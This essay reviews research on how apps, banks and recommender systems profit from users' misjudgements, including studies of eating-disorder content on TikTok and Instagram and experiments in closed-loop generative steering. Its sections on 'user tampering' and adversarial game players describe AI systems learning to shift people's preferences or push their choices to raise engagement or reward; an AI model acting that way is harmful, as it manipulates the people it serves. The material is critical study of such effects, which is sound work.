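An app that sells advertising earns more from every extra minute of use, whether or not the user would endorse that minute on reflection. If users respond differently to the same feature, the app can earn even more by giving it only to those who will use the app more as a result. In the simplified model, suppose autoplay adds 21 minutes of temptation for one user, which raises their use by 30 minutes, but annoys another, whose liking for the app falls from 70 to 63 and whose use falls by 10 minutes. Giving autoplay to both raises total use by 20 minutes, while giving it only to the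 first raises total use by 30.

Another reason is that some customers misjudge their own behaviour. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) analyses companies that use outside information about these misjudgements when they design their offers. In its main example, a bank charges one fee for the account and another for each dollar of overdraft, and serving customers costs it nothing. All customers expect to overdraw by a small amount, and by less if the fee is higher. Sophisticated customers overdraw by the amount they expected, but naive customers overdraw by $2 more, perhaps because they mistime a bill, and get no benefit from the extra $2.

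If half the customers are naive and the bank has no competitors, the formulas in the paper give these results:

| | One offer for everyone | Separate offer to sophisticated customers | Separate offer to naive customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdraft fee per dollar | $1 | $0 | $2 |
| Account fee | $3.50 | $5 | $3 |
| Bank's profit per customer | $5.50 on average | $5 | $7 |
| Customer's net benefit | $0 if sophisticated, −$2 if naive | $0 | −$4 |

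The bank would lose money by charging everyone the $2 fee. A high fee discourages overdrafts that customers would have valued, so the bank has to attract them with a lower account fee. Once it knows that a customer is naive, it can count on unplanned overdrafts, and the high fee brings in enough to cover the reduction in the account fee. Making naive customers a separate offer raises the bank's average profit from $5.50 to $6 and doubles those customers' losses. The combined benefit to the bank and its customers falls from $4.50 to $4 per customer.

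If the heavy users instead overdrew because they valued the convenience, a bank that could identify them would drop their overdraft fee and charge more for the account, which would raise the combined benefit. The overdraft records alone would look the same in both cases, as the engagement data did for the cello lessons and the betting tips.

Discrimination by naivete doesn't always reduce the combined benefit. For example, a phone company that knows certain customers always avoid charges for extra minutes can give them unlimited calls, so they no longer have to ration their use. Naive customers still pay the charges. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that discrimination by naivete never helps some people without hurting others, as discrimination based on real preferences sometimes does.

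Direct evidence that companies select for naive customers is limited. Studies have found that lenders aimed advertisements for expensive mortgages at less sophisticated groups, and that credit card companies offered less educated people low introductory rates combined with high late fees. These studies don't prove that the companies were selecting for naivete, because education is also correlated with income and credit risk.

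The paper is about fees, but companies could profit in a similar way when people misjudge how much time they will spend. Someone who installs a free game expecting to play for 20 minutes a day, and then plays for two hours, gives the company far more time than they planned. In the phone experiment, however, participants who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by only about six minutes a day, or 4%. Companies therefore seem unable to profit much in this way from the average user. Most of the profit would have to come from a minority who underestimate their use by far more, much as gambling companies earn a large share of their revenue from a few customers.

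### Products that look better than they are

People can also misjudge the product rather than themselves. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) uses "glossiness" for anything that makes a product seem better than it is, such as an attractive appearance or a drawback that comes later.

*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, an earlier working paper by Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023), sets out the model in full. A platform offers a user one product at a time. Each product is either good, in which case it never disappoints, or bad, in which case it eventually does. If a bad product is glossy, the user can't notice its flaws until the gloss has worn off. The user understands all this and becomes more confident in a product the longer it goes without disappointing. The platform always charges what the user currently believes the product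 is worth.

In the model, a platform without AI knows no more than the user. AI lets the platform tell which products start out glossy for this user by studying people with similar characteristics. Because only bad products are glossy, the platform then also knows that these products are bad. The user doesn't realize the platform has this information, so learns nothing from which products it offers.

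Suppose that out of 100 products, 50 are good, 25 are bad and glossy, and 25 are bad without gloss. If a good product is worth $1 and a bad one nothing, the user will pay 50 cents for any product they haven't tried. The platform can use its information in two ways:

- It can avoid the glossy products. Of the other 75, 50 are good, so the user pays 50 cents for something worth 67 cents on average.
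- It can offer a glossy product, so that the user pays 50 cents for something worthless.

The platform's choice depends mainly on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, the user soon discovers the flaws and stops paying, so the platform does better by avoiding glossy products, and AI helps both the user and the platform. If the gloss lasts a long time, a glossy product is the safer source of income, because its flaws stay hidden while the gloss lasts, whereas a third of the other products are bad and could disappoint the user at any moment. The price also rises, because after a long period without problems the user can rule out the 25 bad products without gloss. Of the 75 products that remain, 50 are good, so the user will now pay 67 cents for a glossy product that is worthless. In this case, AI raises the platform's profits and makes users worse off.

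More choice can increase the harm. If a quarter of products are glossy, the chance that at least one is glossy is 44% with two products and 94% with ten. A platform with a large catalogue can therefore nearly always find a glossy product that the user expects to like about as much as the others. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding a product lowers the user's expected welfare if gloss lasts long enough, the user's initial expectations of the products are similar, and the catalogue is large enough.

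The platform in this model learns from people who resemble the user, so it can find only weaknesses that a group shares. The harm in the model comes from false beliefs, so accurate information about the product would end it. Information would not end harm that comes from temptation, since someone may know that they will regret another hour of scrolling and still carry on.

### Competition, subscriptions and experience

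Competition doesn't solve the problem in the bank example. It lowers the account fee, which customers compare, but not the overdraft fee, because naive customers don't expect to pay most of it. With half the customers naive and a single offer for everyone, perfectly competitive banks would pay people $2 to open an account. Sophisticated customers would gain $5.50 and naive ones $3.50. If the banks could tell them apart, these gains would fall to $5 and $3, although the banks would make no profit either way. Sophisticated customers would gain less because naive customers' overdraft fees would no longer subsidize their accounts.

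The glossiness model includes only one platform, and Acemoglu and colleagues leave the effect of competition to later research. Social networks may face less competition than banks in any case. Allcott and colleagues note in their 2026 brief that people join networks that others already use, so a few platforms capture most of the attention.

A company could also compete by selling limits on use to people who know they need them. In the phone experiment, participants valued three weeks of limits at $4.20, and the limits cut their use by nearly eight hours in total. That is about 55 cents per hour avoided, so a company would gain by selling such limits only if it earned less than that from an hour of use. Demand also seems weaker in everyday life than in the experiment, since only 5% of the people surveyed at the start were already using an app to limit their phone use.

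With a subscription, revenue doesn't depend directly on minutes of use. But a company may still want people to feel unable to cancel, and online games with monthly fees have kept some players up all night. Subscriptions also let companies profit from a different mistake. Heidhues and Kőszegi give the example of companies that raise prices for customers whose contracts renew automatically. All these customers expect to look for a better deal in time, but the naive ones don't get round to it.

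The glossiness model largely leaves out reputation. In the model, a user who discovers that a product is bad gives up the product but still trusts the platform. Real users might leave the platform or warn others, which would make manipulation less profitable. This protection is probably weakest when the gloss lasts longest, because complaints then take longest to appear.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that users who understood what the platform knew could protect themselves better by treating any offer other than the product they rate highest as a sign of manipulation, which would leave the platform unable to use its extra information. They leave open whether real users will learn to do this, and what happens when a platform serves sophisticated and naive users together. The phone experiment suggests that experience alone may not be enough. Before each prediction, the researchers told participants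 how much they had recently used the apps, but those who received neither treatment still underestimated their future use in every survey.

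## How recommender systems learn what holds one person's attention

In the last section's models, a company already has some information about how its customers differ. A video app has very little information about someone who has just installed it, so its recommender system has to learn what holds that person's attention from what they do in the app, one clip at a time.

### From one clip to the next

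A recommender system starts by logging behaviour. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) lists the signals that shape TikTok's recommendations. Users give some deliberately, including likes, comments, follows and searches, and others without thinking, such as how long they watch, whether they replay a video and how fast they swipe it away. The average video lasts about 30 seconds, so an hour of viewing produces more than a hundred responses.

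The system also needs a description of the user, which it usually stores as a list of numbers called an embedding. It keeps a list of the same length for each video. To predict how well a video suits a user, a simple system multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Training adjusts all the numbers until the predictions fit the log, without anyone deciding what each number means. People who finish the same videos end up with similar lists, so the system can predict how one of them will respond to a video that only the others have seen.

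For each video it might show, the system then predicts several responses, such as a like, a share and the watch time. Watch time is hard to predict because people with very different habits can have the same average. With 30-second clips, one person may always leave halfway, while another finishes half the clips and skips the rest immediately. Both average about 15 seconds. *FlowTime* (2026), a paper partly funded by the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes a method that predicts the whole spread of likely watch times, with a different starting expectation for each user.

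To rank the videos, the system combines its predictions into one score. A hypothetical formula would be:

score = chance of finishing + 2 × chance of a like + 5 × chance of a share

The company chooses the weights, often by testing them on live users. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) describes such tests on a large short-video platform. Its model predicts whether a user will act during a video, and when. The engineers raised the scores of videos likely to get a late like, reasoning that the viewer had seen more of the video and still appreciated it. This increased watch time by 0.13% and interactions by 3.5%. They also favoured videos that users were likely to react to near an emotional high point. Together, the two changes raised a seven-day retention measure by 0.162%, which the paper equates to about a million more users a day. The late-like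 rule is an attempt to measure appreciation, but the company judged it by engagement.

A system that always showed the video with the highest score would learn nothing about videos it had wrongly scored low. It therefore explores, sometimes showing a video because its score is uncertain. The system then logs the user's response and updates its estimates. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes Kuaishou's advertising system, which serves more than 400 million users and trains continuously on what they see, click, watch and buy. Continuous training might pick up the passing changes in susceptibility described earlier.

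### A worked example

Suppose a feed contains only body-comparison clips and cooking clips, and the system records only whether the user finishes each one. At first it treats every completion rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this starting point a Beta(1,1) prior. It has the same effect as assuming that the user has already finished one clip and abandoned another:

estimated completion rate = (clips finished + 1) ÷ (clips shown + 2)

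The system shows two users ten clips of each type:

| | Body-comparison clips finished | Estimate | Cooking clips finished | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 7 of 10 | 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67 | 5 of 10 | 6 ÷ 12 = 0.50 |
| User B | 3 of 10 | 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33 | 5 of 10 | 6 ÷ 12 = 0.50 |

Both types average 0.50 across the two users. Because their shared appeal is the same, a generic system would not favour either. The personalized system now favours body comparison for A and cooking for B.

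Nobody labelled A as vulnerable, and the system has no category for vulnerability. A may be recovering from anorexia or may be a fitness coach who watches these clips for work, and the record of seven finished clips would be the same either way.

Ten clips are not much evidence. Given these counts, the probability that A is more likely to finish a body-comparison clip than a cooking clip is about 81%, and for B it is about 19%. Thompson sampling, a common method of exploring, shows each type of clip as often as that type is likely to be the one the viewer finishes more. The next clip would therefore have an 81% chance of being a body-comparison clip for A and a 19% chance for B. A would see about four times as many of these clips as B, although A's estimated completion rate for them is only twice B's.

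Without exploration, A would get only body-comparison clips and B only cooking clips. A would have to abandon five clips in a row before the system ranked cooking first, and it would take longer if A finished an occasional clip.

A real system rarely has to start from scratch, because it has data on other users. If people with a history similar to A's usually finish body-comparison clips, the system can favour those clips for A after two or three videos. It would then be relying on a weakness that A shares with a group, as in the glossiness model, and would refine its estimate using A's own responses.

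### Why engagement misreports what people value

Finishing a clip is evidence that it held A's attention, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that engagement can be a very poor measure of what users value on reflection. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. Like the host, the platform in their model tries to make people happy but can observe only what they do.

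In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, there is a probability *p* that the impulsive side moves straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". Only if this doesn't happen can the reflective side decide whether to leave. The reflective side gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Each item also costs the user *W*, the value of what they could have been doing instead. For a user who opens the app, the averages are:

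items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wants. The second covers the items they view after they have had enough. If *W* is 1 and *v* is 2, the formulas give:

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
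| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| Even more moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.909 | 0.90 | 20 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

The last two feeds both produce sessions of 20 items, but one session is worth 20 to the user and the other is worth nothing. A company that sees only session length can't tell them apart. An independent developer whose browser plug-in re-ranked the feed for the user's benefit would have the same problem.

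If the company keeps making the first feed more moreish, sessions get longer until *p* passes 0.909. Visiting is then no longer worth it, and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a company can change only moreishness, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero. This could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

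Moreishness is not always bad for the user, because the content that is hardest to leave may also be more enjoyable. If *v* rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 2 + *p*, the net value climbs from 10 to a peak of about 14.7 at sessions of 12 items, then falls to zero at about 30 items. In this example, engagement and net value rise together for the first two extra items, but engagement keeps rising while net value falls over the next 18.

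The model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate how moreish any real feed is. It also leaves out habit formation. It assumes users correctly foresee how a typical session will go, so they never open an app that makes them worse off on average. Someone who underestimated *p* could keep returning to an app that makes them worse off, though the phone experiment found little such underestimation on average.

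Interviews provide some direct evidence of the conflict in the model. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, interviewed British people aged 18 to 25 who had experienced an eating disorder or disordered eating. Some described a strong impulse to watch eating disorder videos that they considered unhelpful. One said of such a video, "You know you shouldn't, but you do", and added that more and more followed. By her own account, the system was responding to a choice she disapproved of when she made it. The paper covers only the 17 of 30 interviewees who talked about how TikTok affected them, so it can't show how common this is.

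### When a system gains by changing the user

The system in the worked example counts only A's response to the next clip, so making A more interested in body comparison would not raise its score. Changing A could raise the score of a system that also counts later responses.

If developers judge a news recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, it can improve by making better predictions or by making its readers more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) argue that which of these happens depends on the training method as well as the goal.

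In one test, a learner could repeatedly give up half a point now to gain a full point on the next turn. The researchers trained it to maximize only its score on the current turn, so it should not have made this trade, and with a basic training method it almost never did. They then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the learners often began to make the trade, because those that had happened to make it earlier had higher scores when the loop compared them, so the loop copied them. Q-learning, another common method, failed the test in three of five runs even without an outer loop.

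Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service in which showing people an article made them more interested in its topic. With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and the simulated readers' interests changed faster and further. The researchers had built this change in interests into the simulation, so the result shows that a training method can speed up such a change, but not that real readers respond this way. They also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner could gain from reward it had given up earlier. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

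A company's own experiments could act as an outer loop around its ranking model. If engineers test several versions of a feed and keep the one with the best retention, they will favour any version that makes people more dependent on the app, even if the ranking model considers only the next clip. Engineers in the short-video tests described above judged their changes partly by retention, but nobody has shown that those tests favoured versions that increased dependence.

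Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that explicitly plans ahead. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes someone's preferences or opinions to get more engagement later. Clicks reveal only part of a person's interests, and recommendations may change those interests, so a system that plans ahead may have an incentive to influence them.

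Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Following some research on polarization, they assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on posts from their own. The recommender showed each user 30 posts in a row, choosing each one from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received a reward for each click. With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their views. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half mostly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It left the centrist's preferences alone, since changing them would not have brought it more clicks.

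A calculation with partly invented numbers shows why the length of the session matters. The strongly left-wing user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Suppose that eight right-wing posts would raise the first figure to 60%:

| Expected clicks | 12 posts | 30 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing posts only | 4.8 | 12 |
| Eight right-wing posts, then left-wing | 3.2 | 14 |

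Under these assumptions, tampering starts to pay off only after 20 posts, so a system that looked less far ahead would not learn it.

The simulation also included a simple rival policy, which chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then kept using whichever had done best. It got about as much engagement as the trained system. Kasirzadeh and Evans found this worrying because training repeatedly led to tampering even though a safer policy did almost as well. But the result also means that avoiding tampering would have reduced engagement very little in this simulation.

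Both studies are several years old and use small artificial worlds. By the time Kasirzadeh and Evans published their final version in 2023, other researchers had proposed remedies, including penalties for shifting users' preferences. Neither study tested a commercial feed, so they show that there is an incentive to change users, but not that any deployed system has learned to act on it.

### TikTok and eating disorders

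Much of the evidence on what real feeds show vulnerable people concerns eating disorders. Researchers can compare people with and without a diagnosis and can recognize the relevant videos fairly easily. Some studies use data donation, in which people download their records from a platform and give them to researchers.

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy people. According to the main results, quoted in the newsletter article *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, the feeds of people with eating disorders delivered 146% more appearance videos, 142% more exercise videos, 335% more dieting videos and 4,343% more "toxic" videos, which resemble material promoting anorexia, than those of healthy people. The last figure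 means about 44 times as many, though a ratio this large is easier to reach when the healthy group sees very few such videos. People whose feeds contained a greater share of these kinds of videos also had more severe symptoms.

According to a 2026 review by Griffiths and colleagues, people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos, such as by liking them, but much more likely to be shown them. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the feed was responding to passive signals such as watch time. This is plausible, but likes alone could also produce such a gap. In the worked example, a twofold difference in completion rates led to a fourfold difference in exposure, and to complete separation when the system did no exploration, because ranking depends on which item scores higher, not on the size of its lead. Large differences between feeds therefore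 don't show that the system changed anyone's interests or used information about their health.

The participants with eating disorders also found it substantially harder to stop using TikTok. Logged hours alone would not have shown this difference, because both groups used the app for the same amount of time.

The feeds in this study probably reflected existing differences, at least in part. The participants' diagnoses came from health professionals rather than from their viewing history, and people with an eating disorder are likely to linger on videos about food and bodies. The videos may also have worsened their symptoms, but one month of records isn't enough to establish that.

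People looking for help can also be shown harmful material. For *Blurring the Boundaries* (2026), Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues examined 250 TikTok posts with eating disorder recovery hashtags and found that half contained elements that encourage eating disorders, such as weight comparisons. They also analysed the feeds of 42 people with eating disorders, who seem to be the same 42 as in the 2024 study, so this is probably not independent evidence. Participants who received more recovery videos also received far more videos promoting eating disorders. The correlation was 0.91, or 0.81 after adjusting for the total number of videos each person received.

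A recommender could produce this result without information about what the videos mean. If the same people watch both kinds, the videos' embeddings become similar, and watching one kind leads the system to recommend the other. The researchers also suggest that the system links them this way, but their data don't show which kind came first, and some participants may have looked for both.

Personalization can also help people find support. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with people who had eating disorders. Some felt "bombarded" with dieting and fitness advertisements after engaging with material about eating disorders, but many also used social media to find self-compassion content and practical help.

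### Meta's study of teenagers on Instagram

In October 2025, Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* revealed an internal study by Meta, Instagram's owner. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, according to the fuller version of the story, Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. Meta's researchers then examined samples of what these teenagers had seen over three months.

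| Share of what they saw | 223 who often felt bad about their bodies | Other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Content related to eating disorders or judging bodies | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| Provocative or disturbing content more broadly | 27% | 13.6% |

If both groups saw the same number of posts, the 223 teenagers who reported feeling bad, about a fifth of the sample, received roughly 43% of the content in the first row. A filter that protected only those teenagers would miss more than half of it.

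Meta's existing screening tools, built to catch violations of its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. The feed could still concentrate this content on certain users because, as with A's body-comparison clips, ranking requires only a record of how people respond.

Cause and effect are harder to separate here than in the TikTok study, because Meta grouped the teenagers by how they felt after using Instagram. If the posts made teenagers feel bad, those who saw more of them would be more likely to be in the group that felt worse, even if they had been no more vulnerable to begin with. Teenagers who already disliked their bodies may also have looked for such posts. Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the direction of cause and effect.

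Jenny Radesky, a paediatrics researcher who reviewed the study for Reuters, said it supports the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She noted that much of what people see comes from the feed and not from searches. But people can shape their feeds without searching, which also complicates a survey reported in *TikTok, Body Image Content, and User Wellbeing*. In that survey, 51.7% of users said TikTok had shown them content about bodies, diet or fitness that they had not searched for. Some of them may have prompted TikTok to show more of it by watching the first such video to the end.

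### Which came first

Studies that follow people over time could help show whether the symptoms or the viewing came first, but the results so far are weak. The 2026 review by Griffiths and colleagues describes one that followed 252 female students for nine weeks. Those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with TikTok videos about restricting food, and both their symptoms and their engagement increased. But the analysis didn't separate changes within each person from differences between people. A study of 229 Belgian girls over about nine months did separate them and found no significant effect in either direction between TikTok use and body image, but it was too small to rule one out. It also measured only overall TikTok use, so it would miss an effect that depends on what the girls watched.

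Experiments provide firmer evidence that the content itself has an effect, at least briefly. Young women who watched recommended videos about dieting, appearance or anorexia reported lower body satisfaction and self-esteem afterwards. If vulnerable people also receive more of these videos, as the donated data suggest, the feed and the disorder could reinforce each other. Nobody has yet shown this full cycle in the same people.

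NEDC's *A Study of Tiktok Use* describes a project in which the Melbourne TikTok researchers track people's exposure to appearance videos, their body dissatisfaction and their symptoms over six months. This should show whether changes in the feed tend to come before or after changes in symptoms. But something else could cause both changes, so a firm answer about cause would also require experiments that change or remove the personalization.

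## Generating content to fit one person's responses

A recommender system can only show a user clips that already exist. A generative model, which produces new text, images or video, could make a clip for that user, record the response and use it to make the next one.

### From choosing to making

Suppose a system can vary 20 features of a short video, such as the speaker's voice and the speed of the cuts, and each feature has five settings. That allows 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, different videos, too many for the system to try. If the effects of the features add together, as Tinbergen found for sign stimuli, the system can test each feature separately, using at most 100 videos to try every setting. But if a joke works only in one voice, testing features separately can miss the best combination.

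A generator can also make things unlike any existing item a recommender could choose. No photograph of a gull looks like a thin red rod with white rings, so a recommender choosing among gull photographs could never have shown that rod to a chick.

Generation adds less when the existing content is already good. If how strongly videos attract one person follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 random videos is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million is about 4.9. A large platform therefore probably already has a video that suits A extremely well. If its recommender can find that video, a generated one would have to suit A even better to add anything.

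In a closed loop, the generator produces an item, the person sees it, a log or sensor measures the response, and an update changes what the generator produces next. An open-loop system follows the same plan no matter how the person responds.

### What each response reveals

The amount of information in a person's responses limits how fast the loop can learn. Engineers measure information in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Skips and likes provide very few bits. EEG (electroencephalography), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, produces far more data. In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) recorded from 59 electrodes 250 times a second, which gives the figure in the last row below. The other rows are rough estimates.

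| Signal | Data in one minute | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips and likes | With 30-second clips, a few yes-or-no answers | Whether a clip held attention | Doesn't show why |
| Viewing time | Two or more durations | When attention faded | Mixes interest with habit and distraction |
| Conversation | Perhaps 40 typed words | Worries, plans and reasons | People leave things out |
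| EEG | 885,000 numbers | Roughly what the person is looking at | Mostly noise |

EEG yields less useful information than its volume of data suggests. Li and colleagues trained models to predict EEG responses to images, and the best model's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.34 with the real recordings, which corresponds to about 11% of the variation. By their lower estimate, noise would limit even a very good model to a correlation of about 0.39. Their live EEG task also showed each image for five seconds, so it could score at most 12 images a minute. Conversation may reveal more in practice, because a person can tell the system directly that they haven't slept since their divorce, while weeks of skipped clips would only hint at it.

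Even a simple comparison takes a long time with one person. A system would need to show A about 770 clips, half of them with some change, to tell by the usual statistical standards whether the change raises A's chance of finishing a clip from 50% to 60%. That would take more than six hours. The system could get 770 responses from 770 users in half a minute, but it would learn how the change affects users on average, not how it affects A. If it tests only on A, it could act on weaker evidence, as Thompson sampling does, and accept more mistakes.

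### Steering images by brain activity

Brain recordings can reveal some of a person's tastes. In *Brain-computer interface for generating personally attractive images*, Spapé, Davis and colleagues (2021) showed 30 volunteers artificial faces and asked them to concentrate on the ones they found attractive. Software learned to recognize each person's brain response to those faces, then generated a new face that combined what the person seemed to like. According to the University of Helsinki, the new faces matched people's preferences with over 80% accuracy in a double-blind test against matched controls.

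The volunteers were looking for attractive faces, so the EEG may mostly have recorded which faces they chose to concentrate on. Having them press a button for those faces might have worked just as well. The system also learned their preferences first and then generated faces to match, without adjusting further.

MindPilot does continue to adjust. It looks for an image that produces brain activity as similar as possible to a target pattern. The system keeps a score for every image, and after each round it updates the scores of the best ones:

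new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × measured similarity to the target

The system then picks the next images at random, favouring those that scored high and those similar to them. To make a new image, it blends the embeddings of two high-scoring images and passes the result to an image generator. It uses a statistical model of the results so far to help decide how to change the image next.

Li and colleagues ran most of their tests without live participants. In place of a person, they used software trained on stored EEG from 10 people to predict the brain's response to an image. They then tested a separate group of 10 live participants, whose average age was 21, on two tasks.

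| Test | What responded | What steered the images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Software trained on 10 people's stored EEG | Predicted EEG | Average similarity to the target of 0.60 for random images, 0.74 after one step and 0.85 at the best step |
| Matching a memorized picture | 10 live participants | Live EEG | People rated later images as more similar to the picture |
| Improving mood | 10 live participants | People's own ratings | Average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from sad (0) to happy (1) |

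In simulated runs of ten rounds with five target images, the loop came closer to the target than random selection or a generator without feedback. The 0.85 figure is from the best step, so part of the gain probably comes from having more tries. The gain after the first step ranged from 0.02 to 0.18, depending on whose EEG the software imitated.

The live matching task was the only one in which real brain activity steered the images. Each participant spent a minute memorizing a picture and then rated new images for similarity to it, but the system used only the EEG to choose the next images. When the researchers checked whether the EEG scores agreed with the ratings, they left out four of the 10 participants because of poor recordings, but they documented no numerical cut-off.

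The system improved mood without using brain data. But a search that moved everyone towards generally pleasant pictures would also have raised the ratings, so this result doesn't show that the system learned anyone's personal taste.

*Generative AI-Based Closed-Loop fMRI System* (Kasahara, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues, 2024) proposes using fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to guide the generation of images that strengthen a mental state, such as fear. The paper reports no experiment. The participant would first rate how strongly various images evoke the state. These ratings would link the state to image features for that person, because Kasahara and colleagues expect the most effective images to differ between people. A decoder would then estimate the strength of the state from brain scans, and a generator would make an image to strengthen it. Meanwhile, the participant would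 try to change their own brain activity so that the decoder misread it, and the generator would make another image.

The purpose is to study how people might resist manipulation. An earlier study suggested that people can intentionally interfere with this kind of decoding. Kasahara and colleagues warn that an inaccurate decoder could make the images change unpredictably, and that an accurate one could cause intense distress if the target were fear.

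Activating a chosen pattern in the brain is also very different from causing compulsive use. In MindPilot, the live EEG target was the activity associated with a memorized picture, not a craving. Even when a system generates a face that a person finds attractive, the person may have no trouble looking away.

### Steering choices in simple games

Systems can steer behaviour without brain data. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained an "adversary", a program that learns to push people towards a chosen behaviour by setting the next reward or symbol in a simple game.

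Training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many games, so the researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game. They then trained the adversary against this network and tested the adversary on 157 new players.

In each round, players chose left or right and found out whether they had won a cent. The adversary decided before each choice which sides would pay, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the whole game. Players still chose the target side 70% of the time. The adversary put rewards on the target side when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other side's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that side.

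An adversary trained on the network that imitated people reached 76% against it, while one trained against a standard learning algorithm reached only 58%. The first adversary's success therefore depended on how people in particular learn. It drew on the behavior of many people for this, but it also used each player's own choices to time its rewards.

In a second task, players had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The adversary in this task was open-loop, meaning it could rearrange the symbols but received no information about the individual player. The 139 players who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

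The third game tested trust. Players could invest money with the adversary, which received three times the amount and chose how much to return. When Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded the adversary for its own earnings, it returned a lot at first, then less, and nothing in the last round. The same method produced fairer outcomes when they rewarded the adversary for equal earnings.

A hand-written rule did about as well as the learned adversary in the left-or-right game. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, based the rule on the idea that people like regularity. It pays out on the target side in a recognizable pattern and interrupts the pattern whenever the player tries the other side. In a competition with the same limit on rewards, 262 players chose the target side 69.8% of the time, although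 some became strongly attached to it and others showed little preference. Players who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the others found 24.6, so people with a strong preference earned less money.

The pattern rule beat every other entry, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues take this as support for designs that begin with a psychological insight. The competition's organizers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, conclude instead in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that mathematical models of choice worked best. They may disagree partly because the competition had two tracks. The pattern rule reacted to each player, while some entries followed a fixed schedule.

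Ordinary behaviour may also reveal who is easy to steer. George, Iyer and colleagues used small neural networks in *Attractor Inversion* to study the left-or-right and key-pressing tasks. A measure of how people behaved before the manipulation correlated at −0.60 with their susceptibility to it. About 36% of people resisted, and they had been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand. A company could use such a measure to choose targets, but George and colleagues propose it for audits that flag users whose behaviour drifts outside its natural range.

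These games differ greatly from a video feed. Each reward was worth a cent, so players had little reason to guard against manipulation, and favoring left over right for a few minutes isn't compulsive use.

### The "digital heroin" argument

Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated* that personalized generation could become the next wave of addictive media, which they compare to "digital heroin". They expect generative models to shorten the feedback loop to seconds, so that a system can adapt its output while the person is still watching. They predict that if companies use this ability to maximize engagement, it will lead to unprecedented compulsive use, with adolescents at particular risk.

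Their evidence comes from clinical observations of social media addiction and from neuroscience research on dopamine and feedback. It supports the concern that engagement-driven media can harm some people, but it doesn't show that generated content would be much harder to resist than a good recommender's choices. The comparison with heroin depends on that forecast. Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026) argues that heavy use of generative AI already leads to behaviour associated with addiction, but acknowledges that medicine does not formally recognize it as addictive and that some researchers prefer the term "problematic use".

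In a direct test, the same people would use a generated feed and the best available recommended feed in random order, and researchers would measure how much longer they spent on each than they had planned. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

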